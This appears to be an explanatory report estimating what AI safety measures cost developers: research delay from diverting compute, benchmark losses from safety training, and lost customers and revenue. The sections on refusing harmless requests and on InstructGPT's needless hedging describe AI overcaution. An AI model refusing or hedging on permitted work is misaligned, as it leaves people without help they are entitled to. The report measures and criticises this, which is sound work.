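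Gan's equation for the pace of research is:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the developer's total compute and x is the share that goes to research, so research gets xK. F is the current model's capability, and φ(F) is how productive that model makes research, since better models help build their successors. The exponent ε describes how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and halving it cuts the pace by 29%.

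Gan applies the equation to a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this transition would take 18 months at full speed. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, with 50% going to research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

Suppose safety research takes one percentage point of compute from research for the whole period. Research then has 49% of compute instead of 50%, which is a cut of 2%. Because of the exponent, the pace falls by only about 1%, and 1% of 18 months is 0.18 months. The actual delay is shorter still, because compute keeps growing and the slowed developer does its later work with more chips than it would have had on the original schedule. If x is the starting research share, G the growth rate of compute and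 T the length of the period, each small unit of research share delays the end by:

(1 − e^(−εGT)) ÷ (Gx)

With compute doubling every six months, G is 0.1155 a month. The formula then gives 11.2 months per unit of share, or 0.11 months (about three and a half days) per percentage point.

This calculation depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, describes a developer that starts the same research programme a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can follow the original path, always a year behind, using one eighth of its compute instead of half.

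The estimate of 0.11 months holds only for small changes. In one example on Dean and Larsen's website, capability research takes 66% of compute. In another, rules to slow AI development have cut that share to 20%. If we take 66% as the starting share in Gan's scenario and cut it to 20% throughout, the scenario lasts about 25 months instead of 18. The equation therefore gives a delay of more than seven months, whereas multiplying the delay from the first percentage point cut by 46 would give only four.

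Nobody has measured ε well, but another estimate is close to Gan's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which compute has an exponent of 0.45 and research labour, human or AI, has 0.55. With 0.45 in Gan's formula, losing a point of compute still causes a delay of about 0.11 months. But AI agents also need compute. If they did all the research work and ran on the research compute, losing some of it would reduce both experiments and labour, so the two exponents would add up to 1 and the delay per point would be 0.15 months. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, so the right exponent may be rising from about a half towards 1.

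### Should customers or research give up the compute?

A developer that wants more compute for safety can take it from research or from customers. Gan compares the two options by the services customers lose, counting both the amount and the quality of the AI work they receive. Customers lose services immediately if the compute is taken from them, and later if it is taken from research, because better models arrive later. Taking compute from research may also delay the end of the research programme, when its chips could be used to serve customers if they are suited to serving models.

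Gan calculates these losses for a developer that has already raised safety's share to 14.8% and cut customers' share to 35.2%. We can convert his results into days of service, where one day is the average daily amount customers would have received over the 18 months. Customers lose 6.9 days if one more percentage point for safety comes from their own share. When the point comes from research, they lose 11.6 days if they could have used all the chips that research frees at the end, or 6.5 days if they could have used none.

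Counting only what is lost, customers are clearly the better source of compute in the first case, and there is little difference in the second. But Gan also counts the reduction in risk. Slowing research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, so in his model a point taken from research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 25% more than a point taken from customers. This makes research the better source in the second case. Customers remain the better source as long as they will get more than 63.5% of compute after the research programme ends. The 25% depends on how productive safety research is. If it is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, a point taken from research no longer reduces risk more than a point taken from customers.

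The break-even share of 63.5% depends heavily on the assumptions. The delays in the table for a 35% research share and for an exponent of 1 come from the formula above, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Assumption changed | Delay per point of research compute | Customers are the cheaper source if they later get more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 months | 63.5% of compute |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 0.09 months | 97.4% |
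| Research starts with 35% | 0.16 months | 46.6% |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 0.08 months | 98.2% |
| Exponent of 1 | 0.15 months | 41.1% |
| Scenario lasts 9 months | 0.07 months | 60.6% |
| Scenario lasts 36 months | 0.15 months | 60.9% |

When research already has a large share of compute, or responds weakly to it, each percentage point taken from research causes less delay, so research becomes a better place than customers to take compute from. The length of the scenario hardly affects this choice, because over a longer period each research cut causes more months of delay, but customers would also have to give up compute for longer.

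The answer depends even more on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that customers need four times as much service to get twice the value. If they needed 16 times as much, they would already be short of compute they valued highly, and research would be the cheaper source of compute whatever happened to the freed chips. Evidence about how customers respond to prices could narrow the range of plausible values.

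The size of the safety programme matters for the same reason. The more compute it takes from customers, the more valuable each remaining unit is to them. In Gan's main scenario, once customers have given up about 30% of their services over the 18 months, research becomes the cheaper source of further compute, even if customers could later use all the freed chips.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply

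Gan tests this choice against figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. He calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use of its models and free users.

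In Gan's scenario, once research takes more than 64% of compute, taking safety compute from research gives up less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. The 73% is above that threshold, so he concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from research. This is uncertain because free users and internal use could easily account for more than nine of the 73 points, which would put research below 64%. Research's share of compute also differs between companies and changes quickly. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025.

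The same accounts let us convert Anthropic's 6% into a share of all its compute. If research and development took at most 73% of the total, and the week in July was typical, safety work took at most about 4.4%, which is close to the 5% in Gan's scenario.

The filing suggests that research chips can also serve customers, since it describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company can direct to any use. But Gan notes the filing's warning that leased or dedicated equipment may suit the company poorly if its needs change.

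"Cheaper" in this model means cheaper for customers. Gan models a single developer and represents its rivals only by a limit on how late each advance may arrive. But a developer that fears losing its lead may value a week of research far more than its customers do, and so may prefer to ration customers.

### What a 5% filter costs in days

Suppose a developer uses 27% of its compute to serve paying customers, and adds a filter that increases that use by 5%. The filter then needs 5% of 27%, or 1.35 percentage points of the developer's total compute. Taking this from research would delay an 18-month programme by roughly 0.15 months, or four to five days, at 0.11 months per percentage point.

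The same calculation works for the classifiers described earlier, if we assume that the developer runs them on all paid traffic.

| Overhead on paid traffic | Compute needed | Delay if research supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | 0.27 points | About 1 day |
| 5% | 1.35 points | 4–5 days |
| 23.7% (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | 6.4 points | About 24 days |

By this estimate, the research that went into the second version of the classifiers saved a delay of about three weeks.

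The example combines one company's accounts with a scenario Gan built from other people's forecasts and his own assumptions, so it shows only the likely scale of the cost. Some of the assumptions overstate the delay. The 27% is an upper limit, and if customers use so little, research probably has more than the 50% of compute that Gan assumes. If research has 70%, the delay from the 5% filter falls to about three days.

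Other assumptions make the estimated delay too short. The example leaves out free users and the company's own staff, and a filter that also covered them would need more compute. If all traffic, including theirs, took 40% of compute, the filter would need two percentage points of compute, and the delay would be about a week. With an exponent of 1, the original delay would be about six days instead of between four and five.

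The developer might not take the compute from research. If customers absorbed all of the 5% filter's overhead, they would get about 4.8% less compute, and under Gan's assumption about diminishing value, their services would be worth about 2.4% less to them. The developer could also buy more chips. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, an extra 1.35% is $135 million a year. If its compute doubles every six months, as in the scenario, it would only need to buy chips three or four days earlier. But chips may not be available early at a reasonable price, and Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has usually exceeded what the company had.

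The delay of four to five days builds up over 18 months and applies to the last advance in the series. Earlier advances slip by less, or not at all if research is not on their critical path, so the next launch may not be delayed.

### Safety work that also improves the model

Safety compute often advances capability too, but all these estimates treat it as lost to capability research. Training with human feedback made OpenAI's InstructGPT safer and much more useful, and a method for catching a model's lies can also help to catch its mistakes. If a point of safety compute advances capability half as much as a point of research compute would, then moving a point from research to safety delays capability by about 0.06 months instead of 0.11. If it advances capability just as much, the move causes no delay.

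Gan finds that whether this spillover exists matters more for planning than how well safety research works. He imagines a regulator that must fix a developer's compute shares without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In the ten descriptions without spillover, the regulator's best fixed choice leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice from the same options would. When spillover is possible, the gap in Gan's main case can reach 5.9 points. Learning in advance whether there is spillover would remove that gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. This is because spillover changes how much customers lose for a given amount of safety research, so a regulator that knew about it could require more research with the same loss to customers.

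Measuring spillover is hard because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, write that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track which work improves capabilities. They want a rule simple enough for experts to agree on that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it. So they count doubtful cases as capability research and ignore work that uses little compute.

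That rule suits its purpose of limiting how much compute companies use to make models more capable. It's less suitable for estimating how much compute safety work takes, because it will leave out some real safety work. A company's own labels will probably include too much. A company that wants to look responsible, or to argue that safety rules are expensive, has a reason to count doubtful projects as safety work, and a limit on capability research would give it another. Calculating safety's share once with the rule and once with the company's labels would give a rough range.

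Audits can limit relabelling. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could get around their basic logging system, but that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But if the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than the share of compute Anthropic uses for safety.

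Even a perfect compute log would not show what the developer would have run instead of the safety work. If a developer relabels a research project as safety, safety's share of compute goes up, but the developer has given up nothing. The most useful extra evidence would be the list of jobs waiting for chips when the safety work ran, since the jobs at the top of that list are the ones it displaced.

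## How much capability does a model lose to its safeguards?

In published experiments, safety training has lowered models' test scores by between almost nothing and more than 30 points, and it has occasionally raised them. Much of this variation comes from differences between training methods. Many tests have too few questions to show a loss of two or three points, so a reported loss of zero may hide a small loss that the test couldn't detect.

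### Comparing a model with itself

Researchers usually measure lost capability with a benchmark delta, the difference in test score between a model with a safety measure and the same model without it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer), gives a formal version. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the change is:

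Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

The paper defines the safety tax as the size of the drop, or zero if the score stays the same or rises.

Counting every gain as zero makes the average capability loss look too large. Suppose a measure has no effect, and chance typically moves the measured difference by 2.5 points in either direction. Half of all experiments will then show a gain. Replacing those gains with zeros gives an average loss of about one point, although the true loss is zero. Keeping the gains as negative losses avoids this bias when averaging over many tests.

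The two versions of the model need the same prompts, tools, grading and limit on reasoning length. If the measure is a filter outside the model, the test has to include the filter, because testing the model alone would show no loss, whatever the filter blocked.

The comparison should also include how much safety the model gained in exchange for the lost capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends first fixing a safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and then measuring how much capability the model loses in reaching it. Without a common target, a method may appear to preserve more capability only because it improves safety less.

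### How small a loss can a test detect?

A test score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

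If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, its score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If two versions of the model answer separate sets of 500 questions, both scores contain this error, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval then extends about five points either way, so researchers would usually miss a true loss of three points.

Evaluators can measure the loss much more precisely by giving both versions of the model the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right without a safeguard and 388 with it, a loss of 2.4 percentage points. If each version answered a different set of questions, the 95% interval would run from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 2.7. Now suppose both versions answered the same questions, and the safeguarded one failed 20 that the other got right but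 passed 8 that the other got wrong. The standard error falls from 2.6 points to 1.1, and the interval narrows to a loss of between 0.3 and 4.5 points.

Pairing works because some questions are hard for both versions and others are easy for both, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. It helps more the more closely the two versions' results agree, and those of a model and its safety-trained copy should agree closely. If they disagree as often as in this example, researchers need about 4,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss. With separate sets of questions, they would need about 25,000 for each version.

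Models can also give different answers to the same question, so it helps to ask each question several times and average the results. In an example of Miller's where difficulty varies evenly, asking every question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error). More repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds in total, because the choice of questions still adds error. Pairing removes much of that remaining error. For a 164-question test, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error on the difference of about 4 points with pairing alone and 1–2 points with both pairing and averaging. These methods don't measure random variation in the training itself, which researchers can measure only by repeating the safety training as well as the test.

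*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published error estimates are 40–60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. One common mistake is to treat related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error for Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 points to 1.34.

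If evaluators run many tests, about one in 20 will show a "significant" change by chance even if the safeguard does nothing. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### InstructGPT's losses and how OpenAI reduced them

The best-known early measurements come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback. The table gives scores that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt included a few worked examples in every row except the last.

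| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (reading) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Feedback training alone lowered the model's scores by up to 18 points. OpenAI then alternated it with more training on ordinary pretraining text, which seems to have kept the model from losing older skills. This restored most of the lost points and raised three of the scores above GPT-3's, though only barely for SQuADv2. The remaining loss of 1.9 points on DROP could be chance. If Miller's standard error for DROP roughly applies to OpenAI's models, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, though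 comparing the models question by question could reduce it.

However, the result depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Without them, mixing in pretraining data recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP, although it recovered most of the loss on the other tests. A developer could therefore report either a small or a large loss on DROP from the same pair of models.

OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on a small version of the model, penalising it more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour. Even at 100 times the normal strength, the penalty did not fully restore the scores. Mixing in pretraining data worked better but roughly doubled the training time. The complete feedback-training run used only about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so mixing in the data took roughly 0.8%.

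### Safety training for reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model five rounds of safety training on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought. They then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful questions, and its score on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions.

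| Model | Safety data | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 60.4% → 0.8% | 58.6% → 35.4% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 60.4% → 30.8% | 58.6% → 51.5% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 50.7% → 6.3% | 55.6% → 40.4% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 50.7% → 42.1% | 55.6% → 54.5% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 29.5% → 1.2% | 49.5% → 34.8% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 29.5% → 30.5% | 49.5% → 41.4% |

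Huang and colleagues also ran two mathematics tests on s1.1-32B. The model's average accuracy over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain.

The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be due to chance. All three models started from the same base model, which scored 40.4% on GPQA before reasoning training. DirectRefusal brought them back to that level or below, erasing the entire gain from that training on this test. Perhaps the fixed, short thoughts taught the models to stop thinking carefully about any question. To test this, researchers could train a copy on equally short thoughts about harmless questions and see whether it loses as much. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter chains of thought gave a better trade-off, which is some evidence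 against this explanation.

The SafeChain losses are much less certain. DeepSeek32B's one-point loss on GPQA amounts to two questions out of 198. For s1.1-32B, the seven-point average loss includes a ten-point drop on a 30-question mathematics test, or three more wrong answers. Without pairing results by question, the 95% interval for that average runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2. SafeChain had reported that its data sometimes improved reasoning. Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting this, but with errors this large, the two findings may not conflict.

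SafeChain also shows why the safety level matters. DeepSeek32B seems to have lost very little capability with it, but 42% of the model's answers to harmful questions were still harmful. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. But they used small datasets that included no ordinary tasks, and InstructGPT's results suggest that adding such tasks could prevent much of the loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and users' preferences together instead of assuming that some loss is inevitable.

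### Methods designed to avoid the loss

Newer methods are meant to protect a model's reasoning during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes one that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a method that acts earlier, by adding synthetic text to the training data, and needs no new training algorithm. The paper reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities" and says minor changes to the method should deal with it. This is encouraging, but the loss could be larger on other tests and could differ in a much larger model.

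### Losing a skill on purpose

Sometimes a developer wants a model's score to fall. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had found the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and it removed both for the public release but kept general coding tasks.

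Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts, which Maier calls "a rare with-and-without comparison". Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

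The scoring may understate the effect because, according to Maier, a model passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the uncut version would succeed about 54% of the time on a single attempt and the released model about 43%, a gap of nearly 12 points instead of the 9.5 points under three-attempt scoring. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration.

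The 9.5-point drop is intended. It still hurts security staff who would have used the model's hacking skill to find flaws in their own systems, but an estimator shouldn't count it as accidental damage. Any drop in ordinary coding, which uses many of the same skills as hacking, would be unintended.

Published coding scores all went up between K3 and K3.1 Pro. The Kimi launch post reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on an in-house test of long coding tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm measured a rise from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, and from 59% to 61% on SciCode, which tests scientific programming.

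The cuts could have harmed coding despite these gains, because Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more post-training than K3, which may have masked a loss. The uncut version might have scored 61% or 65% on the in-house coding test. Moonshot could find out by running that version on the same coding tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared much smaller models with and without their biological-threat filter and observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

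### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request, is also a loss of capability, because the model could have done the task. Ordinary tests mostly don't detect it.

Anthropic measured over-refusal on real traffic for the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier. The first version increased the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, and the second refused 0.05% of requests. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would get a mistaken refusal about every 13 days with the first version and every 100 days with the second.

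A model can mistakenly refuse a few people far more often than the average suggests. If biologists sent 1% of the requests and received all the mistaken refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the model refused 5% of what they asked. Researchers can also measure over-refusal with harmless questions chosen because they look dangerous, as Yoon and colleagues did. Those questions reveal problems that are hard to see in average traffic, but the model will refuse them far more often than it refuses most users' requests.

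Small refusal rates also matter more when a model works as an agent. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step has the same independent chance of a refusal, and a single refusal stops the work. Refusals would stop about 5% of tasks at a rate of 0.05% per step, and about 32% at 0.38%. An agent that can rephrase its request or try another approach will lose fewer tasks.

A model can also avoid answering without openly refusing. In one test, OpenAI used a prompt instructing models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Feedback training, without pretraining data mixed in, raised the share of truthful answers from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters from 41% to 93%. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell slightly, from 21% to 19%, so most of the apparent improvement came from uninformative answers. Because the prompt encouraged such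 answers, the figures don't show how often the model would avoid answering in normal use.

Separating refusals from errors is useful when reporting a change in benchmark score. If a model's score falls by four points, three of them because a filter blocked questions the model would have answered correctly, the developer can recover most of the loss by adjusting the filter. If the model answers every question but gets more of them wrong, the developer has to change the training.

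### What test scores leave out

A test that is too easy can hide a substantial loss. Suppose a model correctly answers 450 of a test's 500 questions with or without a safeguard, but the safeguard cuts its accuracy on the other 50 from 50% to 40%. Its total score falls by only one point, from 95% to 94%. A model that has memorised the answers from its training data may show no loss, even if its reasoning has become worse.

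A score also doesn't show how long the answer took. With a safeguard added, a reasoning model might match its old accuracy by thinking for 30% longer, which would make the product slower for users and increase the developer's compute bill. Researchers can detect this by comparing the model with and without the safeguard at several time limits and reporting how much text each version wrote.

Most tests also don't deduct marks for needless warnings, lectures or hedging. OpenAI's researchers noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the people rating its answers had taught it to hedge, because OpenAI had told the raters to reward the model for admitting uncertainty.

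Tests can also overstate how much of a loss customers notice. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, even though InstructGPT did worse on DROP and translation. OpenAI found that the public tests mostly covered classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers used its models for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A developer can measure what users lose more directly by randomly assigning each user one version, without telling them which, and recording how often they complain, retry or stop using it.

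### Turning points into weeks

Developers who want to compare a loss of capability with a delay can use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress, and a six-week delay corresponds to about 1.6 points.

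A loss in percentage points on a single benchmark must be converted to index points before it can be expressed as a delay. Suppose leading models gain two percentage points on a coding test for every index point. The safeguard in the earlier example, which lowered the score by 2.4 percentage points, would then lower the index by 1.2 points, a delay of about 31 days. The 95% interval from the paired comparison runs from four to 58 days. Without pairing, it would run from a delay of more than three months to a gain of about five weeks.

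The index is also uncertain. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November, Epoch AI had raised the score to 169, a change equivalent to 11 weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) introduced a method with better-justified uncertainty estimates, which should help researchers judge whether a difference between two models is real.

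A safeguard may also harm only one skill, which the index averages with the others. GPT-6 Astra was two points, or about seven weeks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Lee's overall scores, but three points behind on software engineering. A business that buys a model to write code would care much more about the software engineering score. Converting points into weeks also makes little sense for over-refusal, because a newer and more capable model may still refuse the same chemistry question.

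When progress speeds up, each index point represents less time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend. One model doesn't establish a new trend, but if the pace doubled to 28 points a year, an index point would represent only 13 days of progress.

Even when models improve at a steady pace, a delay and a weaker model affect customers differently. Suppose a developer launches a new model every 26 weeks, each seven points better than the last. If one launch slips by six weeks and the next is on time, customers spend those six weeks with a model seven points worse. If the developer launches on time with a model weakened by 1.6 points, customers have a slightly worse model for all 26 weeks. The average loss is the same, but a customer whose task needs the model's full ability would wait only six weeks in the first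 case and might have to wait for the next model in the second.

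## How can lost customers and revenue be estimated?

A developer that makes its model weaker or more expensive loses sales only if customers notice the change and prefer an alternative. To predict how many will leave, economists use a market-share model, a formula that estimates each product's share of customers from the quality and price of the competing products.

### From appeal to market share

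The simplest widely used version is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974. Each product gets a number, V, for its appeal, which rises with quality and falls with price. Customers also have personal tastes that the estimator can't observe, so the product with the highest V doesn't win everybody. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives McFadden's result. If these tastes are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the share of product *j* is:

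share of *j* = e^(V of *j*) ÷ (the sum of e^V over all products)

Suppose a product has 30% of the market and a safeguard lowers its appeal by 0.1. Its term in the formula is multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and falls from 30 to 27.1, while its rivals' terms still add up to 70. Its new share is 27.1 ÷ 97.1, or 27.9%. The developer loses about 7% of its customers and, if prices and usage per customer stay the same, about 7% of its revenue. A product that starts with 5% of the market would lose about 9%.

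The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, because the developer no longer pays to serve the customers who left. If serving them cost half of what they paid, losing $70 million in revenue reduces profit by $35 million.

### One developer or all of them

If every rival adopts the same safeguard and every product's appeal falls by 0.1, all the terms shrink by the same factor and the product keeps its 30%, provided every customer still buys from somebody. Economists usually allow for customers who don't by adding an "outside option", such as buying nothing, whose appeal the safeguard doesn't change. In every row of the table, the product starts with 30% of all potential customers.

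| Potential customers who start by buying nothing | Revenue lost if one developer adopts | Revenue lost if all adopt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 5.0% |

If a safety measure causes a small drop in appeal *d*, a developer with share *s* loses a fraction of about (1 − *s*) × *d* of its customers if it adopts the measure alone, and about *s*₀ × *d* if every developer adopts it, where *s*₀ is the share of potential customers who buy nothing. Joint adoption therefore reduces the loss a lot in a market where nearly everyone who might want a model already pays for one, and only a little where many people could easily do without one.

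A rule that applies to every company can still move customers between them if it hurts some products more than others. A developer with many biologists among its customers would probably lose market share under a rule on biological questions, even if all its rivals followed it.

### How large is the drop in appeal?

In a logit model, a utility difference of 0.1 means that customers choosing between two otherwise equal products pick the worse one 47.5% of the time. A developer can get a first estimate by showing people unlabelled answers from its model with and without the safety measure, and counting how often they prefer each.

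*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, builds a demand model from votes on LMArena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Users can also vote that both are bad, which Caoui treats as the outside option. Caoui finds that users prefer answers from models with higher benchmark scores and strongly dislike tentative answers. Safety training that makes a model hedge, as InstructGPT did, could therefore drive customers away without lowering the model's benchmark scores.

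*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. An explanation raised their rating of infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals didn't significantly change how users rated the model's other answers, so the dissatisfaction may be mostly confined to the refused question. But the experiment measured satisfaction, and dissatisfied users don't necessarily leave.

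Votes on single answers are an imperfect guide to purchases. Someone who has used two products for months has seen hundreds of answers from each, so luck averages out and a small difference in quality may affect their choice of product more than it would affect a single vote. Habit, price and contracts reduce the effect of quality on that choice.

Lost revenue also depends on whether customers choose a model for each question or one company for everything. Caoui calculates his results both ways to bound what people really do. Suppose a safeguard spoils 1% of answers. Customers who choose question by question will take only that 1% elsewhere. Most customers who commit to one company will put up with the spoiled answers, but those who leave will take all their business with them.

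### How customers respond to price

When a safety measure raises running costs instead of lowering quality, the estimator needs the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage falls when the price rises by 1%. The best-known estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one interface.

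Comparing price and usage across different models is misleading because better models usually cost more. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, but it didn't separate price from quality. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, where quality should be nearly identical. Their estimate of price elasticity was 0.55 before allowing for differences between models, 1.08 after, and 1.11 (95% interval about 0.7 to 1.5) when they compared hosts of the same model on the same day.

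This estimate measures switching between copies of one open model over days, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those switches automatically. It therefore doesn't show how many customers would leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Closed models, which only their creators and licensed partners can offer, rarely change price, so there is little data for a similar estimate. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, still reports large differences between products but gives no elasticity.

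In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a supervised student paper, Lisk (2026) included closed models by grouping them into 20 products by company and tier. Using 27 weeks of data up to February 2026, he estimated an elasticity of 0.78. The estimate rose to 1.10 when he assumed that a third, rather than half, of potential usage lay outside OpenRouter's leading models. Nobody observes that share, so the gap between the two estimates is a fair indication of the uncertainty. A product's average price also falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if the company hasn't changed any prices.

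Suppose a developer charges $1 for usage that costs 50 cents to serve, and a filter adds 10%, or 5 cents, to the serving cost. If the developer absorbs the increase, its margin falls by 10%. If it raises the price to $1.05, it keeps the same margin on each sale but loses 3.7% of usage at an elasticity of 0.78, or 5.3% at 1.11. Its total margin falls by the same percentage as usage, so raising the price loses less money than absorbing the increase at either estimate.

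Elasticities this close to 1 are hard to reconcile with companies maximising their current profits. At an elasticity of 1.11, the developer in this example would make the most profit by charging about $5. Customers may respond more strongly over a year than over a few days, or, as Lisk suggests, companies may be keeping prices low to win business while the market grows. In the second case, a lost customer costs the developer more than the margin on this year's sales.

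### Where departing customers go

The evidence suggests that customers who leave a product don't switch to the others in proportion to market share, which is what a plain logit model assumes. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter around three model launches between January and April 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but usage of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without a visible drop in usage of other models.

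This is weak evidence that rivals lost nothing. OpenRouter's daily usage grew about fivefold in those three months, so a rival could lose many potential new customers while its usage stayed level or rose. Fradkin also had no comparison group, and another event in the same week, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have hidden a loss. OpenRouter doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT directly, and much of its traffic comes from programming and role-play apps.

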